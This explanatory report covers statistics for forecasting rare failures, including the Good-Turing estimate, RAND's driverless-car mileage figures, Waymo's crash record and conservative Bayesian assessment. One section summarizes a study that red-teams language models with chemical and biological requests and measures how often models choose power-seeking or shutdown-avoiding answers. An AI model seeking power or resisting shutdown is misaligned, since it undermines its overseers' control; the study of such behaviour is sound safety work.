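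The choice between a lognormal and a power law makes a large difference only beyond the range of the data. Suppose the true failure rates of a program's faults are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 4 in the natural logarithm, or a factor of about 55. Engineers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. They measure the remaining failure rate after 1,000 and 10,000 hours and draw a power law through the two points.

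| Hours of use | Failure rate remaining | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 million | 0.02% | 0.3% |

A forecast that assumes a power law when the tail is lognormal is about twice the true value at a hundred times the data, an error many engineers would accept. At ten thousand times the data, it is about 15 times the true value. Assuming a lognormal when the tail is a power law makes a system look safer than it is.

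Even if the tail is known to be a power law, forecasting how much data is needed requires an accurate exponent. Cutting the unseen probability tenfold takes 10^(1+1/a) times as much data. If a is 1 and an analyst estimates 1.2, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5. If a is 0.1 and the analyst estimates 0.12, also 20% too high, the forecast is too low by a factor of 46.

### The Good-Turing estimate

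To estimate the current unseen probability without fitting a curve, statisticians divide the number of singletons, the kinds that have appeared exactly once, by the number of observations n. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this method in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center (Favaro and Naulet, 2023, *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*).

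This works because an observation would have been new to someone who had seen all the others if and only if its kind appears once in the record. The share of these singletons is therefore the share of observations that would have been new given the rest of the record. The expected value of the estimate is Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^(n−1), which is the unseen probability U after n − 1 observations.

Suppose a robotaxi company has logged 2,000 incidents in which a car needed human help, and its staff have sorted them by type.

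| Times the kind has appeared | Number of kinds | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 48 | 96 |
| 3 | 22 | 66 |
| 4 | 13 | 52 |
| 5 | 9 | 45 |
| 6 or more | 68 | 1,501 |
| Total | 400 | 2,000 |

The Good-Turing estimate is 240/2,000, or 12%, so about one in eight of the next incidents will be of a kind the company has never logged. Using the frequencies in the log directly would give every unseen kind a probability of zero.

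The estimate depends on how accurately the staff sort incidents into kinds. If they decide that half of the singletons are variants of kinds already on the list, the estimate drops to 6%. Wrongly labeling incidents as new kinds raises the estimate, and the overestimate is proportionally larger when the true figure is small. If the staff mislabel 2% of incidents this way, a true unseen probability of 12% is estimated as 14%, but a true value of 0.1% is estimated as about 2%.

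Repeats with a common cause also distort the estimate. A log that counts both Phoenix collisions with the towed pickup has no singleton for that kind of event, although the fleet in effect encountered it only once. If every unusual situation produced two incidents in this way, the log would contain no singletons and the estimate would be zero.

### Why a heavy tail helps

A heavier tail leaves more unseen, but it also makes the unseen amount easier to estimate, because it keeps producing singletons and a larger count has a smaller relative error. For power-law tails, Ayed and colleagues show that the relative error of the Good-Turing estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2(1+a))), where a smaller a means a heavier tail, and that no other estimator's error can shrink faster for every such tail. Halving the error takes about 4.6 times as much data when a is 0.1 and 16 times as much when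 a is 1.

If each kind is half as common as the one before, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected number of singletons stays at about 1.4 however long the record grows. The actual number is usually between zero and three, mostly by chance. In a million observations, one singleton gives an estimated unseen probability of one in a million, and no singletons gives an estimate of zero. Neither estimate is reliable, despite the large sample.

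Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator of the unseen probability has a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Their proof starts from a distribution in which each kind is half as likely as the one before. It splits each rare kind into two parts, one with a quarter of the probability and the other with three quarters, and the statistician doesn't know which is which. They compare two distributions that differ in one of these splits. With a probability that does not vanish as the record grows, both distributions produce exactly the same record while the unseen probability in one is 1.4 times that in the other. Any estimator must give the same answer for both, so for one of them it is off by at least a sixth of the true value.

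That proof guarantees only about a one in 10,000 chance of failure, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to improve this figure. Favaro and Naulet proved a much stronger result, that for any estimator, any number of observations and any relative error below 100%, some distribution makes the estimator miss by more than that error with a probability as close to 1 as you like.

Suppose one kind makes up nearly everything and the record contains only that kind. The other kinds could have a total probability of one in a billion or one in a trillion, and the record would look the same.

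A guarantee on relative error needs an assumption about the tail. Favaro and Naulet prove that assuming the tail eventually follows a power law isn't enough. For each such tail, the Good-Turing estimate becomes accurate as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. A guarantee at a given sample size also requires an assumption about how quickly the tail approaches the power law, and nobody can check that for kinds that have never appeared.

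An absolute error is much easier to control. Favaro and Naulet give confidence bounds that hold for any frequencies, as long as the observations are independent. For the log of 2,000 incidents, where the estimate is 12%, their formulas give a lower bound of zero and a 95% upper bound of about 30%. The range is wide partly because the formulas are somewhat too pessimistic, as Favaro and Naulet say. If the log grows to 200,000 incidents along the same power law, the estimate is 1.9%, with bounds of 1.4% and 2.4%. An operator who only has to know that less than 3% of incidents will be new then needs no assumption about the tail.

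### Predicting new discoveries

The Good-Turing estimate applies only to the next observation. Fisher and colleagues asked in 1943 how many new species a naturalist would find by doubling the length of a survey, and in 1956 Good and Toulmin found a formula for estimating such numbers.

Let the extra sample be t times as large as the first. A kind with probability p is missing from the first sample with probability e^(−np), and turns up in the extra one with probability 1 − e^(−tnp). Expanding the second expression in powers of t, and multiplying by the first, gives terms of the form t^r e^(−np) (np)^r / r!, with alternating signs. Apart from t^r, each term is the probability that the kind has appeared exactly r times in the first sample. Adding up over all kinds, the expected number of new ones is

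t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and so on. No unknown probabilities remain in the formula.

Doubling the log corresponds to t = 1. The first five terms add up to 240 − 48 + 22 − 13 + 9 = 210, and the later ones hardly change the result. The company should expect about 210 new kinds in its next 2,000 incidents.

The formula breaks down when t is much above 1, because it multiplies the counts by powers of t, which magnify any chance variation in them. For an extra sample three times as large as the first, the same five terms are 720, −432, 594, −1,053 and 2,187. Their running total goes from 720 to 288, 882, −171 and then 2,016, and the swings get larger after that. One more kind seen five times would change the estimate by 243.

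Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proved in 2016 that, with no assumption about the frequencies, it is possible to predict accurately how many new kinds will appear in an extra sample up to roughly log n times the size of the first, but not beyond, where n is the number of observations in the first sample. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, increasing the first sample from a thousand observations to a million only about doubles that multiple.

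Assuming a power law removes that limit. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the number of singletons divided by the number of kinds estimates 1/(1+a), the exponent at which the number of kinds grows. The log has 240 singletons among 400 kinds, which gives an exponent of 0.6 and a value of about 0.67 for a. Doubling the log would then add 400 × (2^0.6 − 1) = 206 new kinds, which agrees well with the Good-Toulmin estimate. Quadrupling it would add 519, and the formula can be applied even to a millionfold increase. But the estimates beyond doubling depend entirely on the tail continuing to follow the same power law, and in Adams's data it did not.

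These estimates also assume that the process producing the observations stays the same. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) examines an AI system for which this is not true. The system generates candidate discoveries, checks them, and retrains on those that pass, which changes what it generates next. A Good-Turing estimate from the latest batch reflects how varied that batch is, so it can misstate how much remains to be discovered. If early successes make the system repeat itself, the batch may contain few singletons, and the estimate will be low even though most of the field is unexplored. The estimate can also be too high, because something that appears once in the latest batch may have appeared in an earlier one.

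Avestimehr and colleagues show that the power law for discoveries can still hold under retraining if something keeps pulling the system back toward a fixed, broad distribution. The number of attempts needed to find D different things is then proportional to D^(1+a). With the exponent from the incident log, doubling the number of discoveries would take 3.2 times as many attempts.

### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

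Forecasters can also measure how close each event came to disaster, rather than sorting events into kinds. A version of Mossel and Ohannessian's theorem shows that no estimator can reliably give, for every distribution, the probability that the next measurement will exceed the largest so far. Forecasters must again assume something about the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supplies a reasonable assumption, because under fairly general conditions the tail of a distribution approaches one of only three shapes.

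*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this to language models. A developer might test a model on a thousand queries before release, and users might then send it billions. If none of 900 test queries produces a certain harmful behavior, the rule of three implies only that its rate is probably below one in 300. There could still be up to about 300 cases in 90,000 queries.

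A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can give a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer. A query that has never produced one can still have a probability of one in a million or one in a thousand, and a simple count of harmful answers does not distinguish between the two.

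Jones and colleagues then asked how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Their method assumes that the probabilities, after a transformation, have a Gumbel tail. In practice this means that if p is the highest probability among n queries, −ln p falls as a power of n. They fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in each test set. If −ln p is 20 for 100 queries and 10 for 1,000, for example, each tenfold increase in queries halves it, so it should be 5 for 10,000 queries and 2.5 for 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are two in a billion, one in 22,000, 0.7% and 8%.

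The main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, and the researchers divided these at random into small test sets and much larger sets that represented real use. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and their base models.

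Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tried, from 100 to 1,000 test queries and from 10,000 to 90,000 in use, the share was 72%. The misses could be large, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

For comparison, they fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p using all the test queries. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the true value, the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to err on the side of caution.

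The gap between the two methods was wider when they estimated the fraction of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold that no test query had reached. The Gumbel method was off by about 0.8 powers of ten on average, and the lognormal by 3.3 to 4.0. Much of the Gumbel method's advantage may come from fitting only the ten riskiest queries, while the lognormal curve had to fit all of them, most of which were nowhere near causing harm. The result therefore does not show that lognormal tails are wrong in general.

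The chance that at least one of many queries succeeds can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small chances add up. The Gumbel forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average, and the lognormal forecasts by 2.5.

Jones and colleagues also ran experiments without hostile users. They gave a model 100,000 different instructions about its role, such as assisting in sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal forecasts. A model's answers to these questions may be a poor guide to what it does when it is free to act.

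Ten queries is a small number for fitting a line, and a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. The experiments also stopped at 90,000 queries for the highest risk and 500,000 for the combined risk, far below the billions that a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but like an engineer extrapolating a power law, they are assuming that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data.

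The more serious limitation is the assumption that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both came from the same pool. Real attackers change their queries when they learn what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. Jones and colleagues suggest testing on queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries come in. That would help if use changes slowly, but it would give little warning of a new kind of attack.

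## How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. Human drivers average 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence about the fleet's death rate.

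### The RAND calculations

The smallest of RAND's figures assumes a perfect record. It comes from the same calculation as the rule of three, but for any confidence level C. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the number of miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles and C at 95%, demonstrating safety requires 275 million failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Covering that distance would take the fleet 12.5 years. The requirement rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

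Even an excellent fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, so "Driving to Safety" also calculates how far a fleet must drive for its death rate to be measured to within 20%. A count of x independent events has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. That share is 20% when x is (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths. A safer fleet would have to drive farther because it would have fewer deaths per mile. At a tenth of the human death rate, it would need 88 billion miles.

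The last calculation is for a company that wants to show that its cars are better than human drivers. Let H be the human death rate and λ the fleet's true rate. The distance needed is

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))².

Here z₁ is 1.645, which gives a fleet no better than human drivers at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance that a better fleet passes. If the fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the test takes 5 billion miles at 50% power, where z₂ is zero, but half of such fleets would fail by chance. At 80% power, z₂ is 0.842 and the test takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the imaginary fleet.

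Injuries and crashes need far fewer miles because they are about 70 and 170 times as common as deaths.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% better than the human one, at 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

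Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They called for other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing, and for regulations that change as evidence comes in.

Software engineers had made a similar argument in 1993. Butler and Finelli of NASA, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that some programs whose failure could kill people must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing would give enough confidence in them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the problem of "ultra-high reliability". A common target in civil aviation is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Demonstrating it by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.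 The human standard for driving is much easier to test, since it is about one death per 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour. But car companies may aim much higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest one death per 10 billion miles as a likely target, which would take 30 billion miles without a death to demonstrate.

### Large improvements are easier to prove

RAND's figure of 11 billion miles applies to a fleet only 20% better than human drivers. A much safer fleet would need far fewer miles to demonstrate that it is safer, but the formula above can't be used to calculate how many. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, it gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. The formula approximates the number of deaths with a normal distribution, which Kalra and Paddock say requires more than about 30 expected events, and this fleet would be expected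 to have only 0.4 deaths in 177 million miles.

An exact test uses the Poisson distribution instead. The company chooses a maximum number of deaths, then finds the distance over which a fleet with the human death rate would stay within that maximum only 5% of the time. If the maximum is two deaths, the distance is 578 million miles, over which a fleet with the human rate would average 6.3 deaths and one with an 80% lower rate would average 1.3. The safer fleet would pass 87% of the time. Allowing only one death cuts the distance to 435 million miles, but the safer fleet would then pass only 75% of the time. So the safer fleet needs about 580 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of passing.

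| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed for at least 80% power | Most deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 billion | about 120 |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 580 million | 2 |
| 90% | 440 million | 1 |
| 100% | 275 million | 0 |

The company doesn't know in advance which row will apply, and it can't just keep checking until it passes. Suppose it checks for zero deaths at 275 million miles, then for at most one at 435 million and at most two at 578 million, and announces success the first time it meets the standard. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass at some point 9% of the time instead of 5%. Further checks would raise that chance. Statisticians have stricter tests that allow for repeated checks, but these require more miles.

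### Where Waymo's fleet stands

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Its rate was 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for humans, or about 180 crashes instead of the expected 1,020 or so. These counts are large enough that chance matters little, and a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. If we take the human figure as given, a few million miles could have been enough to show that a fleet this good has fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

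For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own study of crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's own figure of 82% uses a different measure and period, so the two results don't contradict each other. IIHS also criticized the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles.

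At the death rate RAND uses for human drivers, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would result in 2.96 deaths on average. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that its cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate count of fatal crashes.

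Other sources record at least two in that period. The website Humanoid Liability describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal one to involve a truly driverless vehicle. The other was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025), an empty Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another car struck the motorcyclist and drove off. In August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

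If the true total through June was two deaths, the record is consistent with almost any plausible view of Waymo's safety. A fleet with the human death rate would have two or fewer deaths 43% of the time. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

Waymo is accumulating miles much faster than RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, which would cover 22 million a year. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's total had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace it will reach 580 million around the end of 2027, though 11 billion would take until about 2080. But RAND was asking whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them. Waymo collected these miles by running a taxi service, which exposed other road users to any risk the cars posed while it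 gathered the evidence.

### Involvement and fault

According to the accounts above, a Waymo did not initiate either the Tempe or the Dallas crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), which reproduces details of Waymo's federal filing on Tempe, warns that involvement in a crash does not establish fault. The same caution applies to less serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or triggered an airbag, and finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

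The human benchmark counts every death, whoever was to blame. If we leave out crashes Waymo didn't cause, the comparison is fair only if we also leave out crashes that human drivers didn't cause. If that halved the benchmark, the test would need twice as many miles. Counting only at-fault crashes would also give a car no credit for avoiding other people's mistakes, which is part of driving well.

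Another mismatch is that a fleet's record counts every crash that one of its cars was in, while the national death rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo's page gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, yet each car has had a crash after 100. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average and each killed one person, human drivers would be involved in about 4.4 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance instead of three. Comparing Waymo's fatal crashes with RAND's figure is therefore somewhat unfair to Waymo.

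The 95% reduction in serious crashes could stand in for the missing evidence about deaths if the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. Among human drivers, roughly one serious crash in twenty is fatal. By Waymo's definition, both of its fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones, which would make its share two in three. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance or to how other people drove. Still, these figures are a poor basis for assuming that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

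### Which roads, and which human drivers?

RAND's rate covers every road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times the average. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the benchmark and increase the miles needed. Waymo's cars, by contrast, drive mostly on city streets in places with little snow, and Quartz notes that they keep to roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

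For injuries, Waymo uses a closer match. It counts crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. The match is still incomplete. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

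Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

An average driver is also a low standard in some ways, since the average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also describes a study of 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer cars account for little of the gap. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

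The choice of benchmark, then, changes the size of Waymo's advantage on injuries but probably not its direction. For deaths, it also changes how long we have to wait for an answer. If the right comparison is a careful driver in a new car on the same streets, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock point out that a fleet that is safer than today's human drivers might not be safer than future ones.

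### Adding what engineers already know

RAND's calculations leave out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao and colleagues consider this a serious omission. A driverless car's main software relies on machine learning, which is hard to verify, but the car may also have a simpler safety system that stops it when something goes wrong. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods, and a good result is a reason to expect few deaths.

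Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with miles on the road, but it normally requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail. When there have been few or no deaths, the prior's invented details can determine the result, as Winkler and colleagues found with the contrast agent.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. An assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst conclusion that any of them leads to. In Zhao and colleagues' main example the assessor has two beliefs:

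- With probability θ, the car meets an engineering goal ε, which is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one.
- No car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, because tires and engines sometimes fail.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on just two death rates. If there have been no deaths, it gives probability θ to ε itself, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The rest goes to a rate barely above the human rate p, because an unsafe car is hardest to detect when it is only just unsafe. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then at least

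θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

| Prior belief that the car meets the goal (θ) | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the same formula. An assessor who thinks the car is as likely as not to meet the goal needs about as many miles as RAND's method requires. A skeptical assessor needs many more, and a confident one needs a quarter as many.

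The last row shows how strongly the result depends on the prior. An assessor who starts out 90% sure needs 69 million miles of driving to gain the last five percentage points, while one who is already 95% sure needs none. The initial 90% comes from engineering evidence, so the 69 million figure depends on how well that evidence supports it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial belief on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, later proved free of dangerous faults. But there is no long record yet of cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and they acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support beliefs this strong.

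They also ask what happens if the car has a fatal crash just after reaching 95% confidence, and the company puts it down to bad luck. By their formula, an assessor with the 90% belief would need about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to regain the same confidence. The requirement is so large because the crash changes which prior is worst. The assessor's beliefs allow a car that meets the goal to be almost perfect, with one death in 10^15 miles. If all the good cars were like that, a single death would be overwhelming evidence that this car is not one of them. The distance needed therefore depends heavily on the lowest death rate the assessor thinks any car could achieve. If that were one death per 100 billion miles, the total distance would drop from about 1.6 billion miles to 710 million.

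A prior that is conservative for one question, meaning that it gives the worst answer, may not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for the car's expected death rate to calculate confidence that the rate is below a bound can give a result that is too optimistic. Winkler and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the newborn's screening test.

### New software and new cities

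All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Waymo's figures combine miles from every version it has used without a driver. The company says that separating them would leave too little data for each version, and that recent versions account for most of the miles anyway. Combining them is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the service has done so far, but it can't show whether a version released last week is as safe as the earlier ones.

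How much an old version's miles count toward a new version depends on how confident the assessor is that the new one is at least as safe. Suppose that version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which together with the 90% belief is enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B's death rate is no higher than A's, A's whole record counts toward B, and B needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, Zhao and colleagues find that B must drive around 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it must drive around 170 million, well over twice as many as A did.

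The same mathematics applies when unchanged software moves to a new city. In that case, φ is the assessor's confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous for the software than the old ones.

The assessor in the 80% case starts out knowing less about B than they once did about A, which explains the seemingly absurd result. A 90% belief that A meets the goal and an 80% belief that B is no worse than A guarantee only a 70% belief that B meets the goal. Starting from 70% without any miles from A, B would need about 190 million miles, so A's 69 million miles reduce the requirement by only about 20 million. With a 99% belief that B is no worse than A, they reduce it by 60 million, from 79 million to 19 million.

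In the worst case, A is nearly perfect and B is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. A's clean record can't rule this out, since it is evidence that A is nearly perfect. If φ is 80%, driving A much further eventually increases the number of miles B needs.

At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, 19 million miles would take about five weeks and 170 million about ten months. A company that is only 80% sure of each major update, and releases one every few months, would never finish proving that its current software is safe. Good evidence before release that an update has made nothing worse is therefore very valuable.

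Waymo's early crash rate in Austin suggests that a good record in other cities was not a safe guide to how its cars would do in a new one. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Austin was the only one of four cities in the IIHS study where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The study's data ended in 2024. Waymo's figures for Austin through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles, but the two results use different measures, so we can't conclude that the cars improved by that much.

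A company might try to avoid the problem by showing that its cars keep getting better. Companies that test cars with a human at the wheel record how often that person takes over, and the rate has tended to fall. Zhao and colleagues think that forecasts from this trend are useful for planning but not for deciding whether a car is safe. People sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes miss a real danger. Even with perfect data, a downward trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. If the latest update has made the car more dangerous, the forecast will be wrong until the new failures show up.

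### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

A log may record that something failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study how much this missing detail matters for a monitor in a driverless car that repeatedly decides whether to allow the car's next planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They use conservative Bayesian inference and count the monitor's decisions instead of miles.

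Knowing which type of mistake occurred makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can matter enormously after a single one. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a mistake. To regain their earlier confidence, an assessor who doesn't know the type of mistake needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who does know needs about 10 trillion.

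Better data makes the task a thousand times harder, again because of the worst case. A monitor that meets its goal might make nearly all its mistakes in one way, say by stepping in needlessly, and almost never make the other kind. A mistake of the other kind in the log would then be strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet its goal. A log that records only "failure" doesn't show which kind occurred. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two kinds of mistake, a single failure of known type reduces their guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

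So the assessor with the coarse log gets a more reassuring answer only because the calculation leaves something out. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of failure types that could have occurred and using the worst result. More detailed logs would help, but they can be hard to produce, because if the monitor stops the car and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop before they can say it was unnecessary.

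These are theorems applied to invented numbers, and Salako and Muhammad have not worked out how monitor failures translate into crashes per mile. They also assume decisions are independent, although a long run without failures may only mean that conditions were easy.

### Proving a rate is different from learning

These mileages are estimates of how far a car must drive to demonstrate its safety, not how far it must drive to learn to handle rare situations. RAND's test would work best on a car that learned nothing during the test, because its death rate would stay the same. A company that corrects its software after every incident should end up with a safer car, but it will know less precisely how safe that car is.

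A developer can fix a fault much faster than it can confirm from road deaths alone that the fix worked. Waymo began sending out its fix for the towed pickup nine days after the two collisions in Phoenix. But suppose a fleet has the human death rate and a fix prevents one death in twenty. By RAND's formula, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles to show that it had become safer than human drivers.

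## Fleet records: finding and fixing failures one at a time

Waymo used a common method, often called drive, fail, fix, to deal with the towed pickup in Phoenix. Its cars drove until something went wrong, its engineers corrected the software, and the cars went on driving. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on software failures assumes that engineers work this way and that every correction succeeds. Critics argue that the method does not work for a long tail even if every correction succeeds, and fleet records show that some corrections fail.

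### The heavy-tail ceiling

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that there can be a limit to how much road testing improves safety. He imagined a fleet that has an unsafe surprise every million miles and drives a billion miles of tests, equivalent to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Its engineers would correct about a thousand faults. But if the surprises come from 100,000 equally rare kinds, as in the second of the two worlds compared earlier, those corrections increase the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

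The ceiling exists only if the real tail is like that. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he acknowledges that engineers can generalize from road data to whole classes of unusual situations, and adds that a car also needs a way to detect when it is facing a surprise.

In 2018 Koopman's examples were mostly strange obstacles, extreme weather and odd behavior. By 2026 Koopman was putting more weight on rare combinations of ordinary things. A car should wait if a crossing guard holds out a stop paddle, but not if the paddle hangs loosely at the guard's side. It should wait for a stop sign that extends from a school bus and ignore one that is folded back. If a student on the corner has a stop sign on their backpack, the car should treat the student as a pedestrian. A thousand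 familiar things can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so a training set can contain every one of those things and still lack most of the combinations.

Koopman now defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. The definition is useful because a developer can fix such a gap quickly by collecting the right data, without waiting for a rare event.

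But he goes further and says that any mistake a car makes without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. Under that definition, no record could contradict the claim that edge cases cause the failures. The definition also hides a third possibility, that the situation was familiar and the software had a fault.

### Fire insurance and a hundred subsystems

AI safety researchers have debated a broader version of the argument, that fixing problems as they come up cannot deal with a long tail in any field. It starts with a hypothetical fire insurance company that takes in $2.5 million a month. The claims follow a power law with a tail so heavy that the average claim is infinite. After every big fire, the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, yet its expected profit is still minus infinity, because the enormous fires that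 dominate the average have not happened yet.

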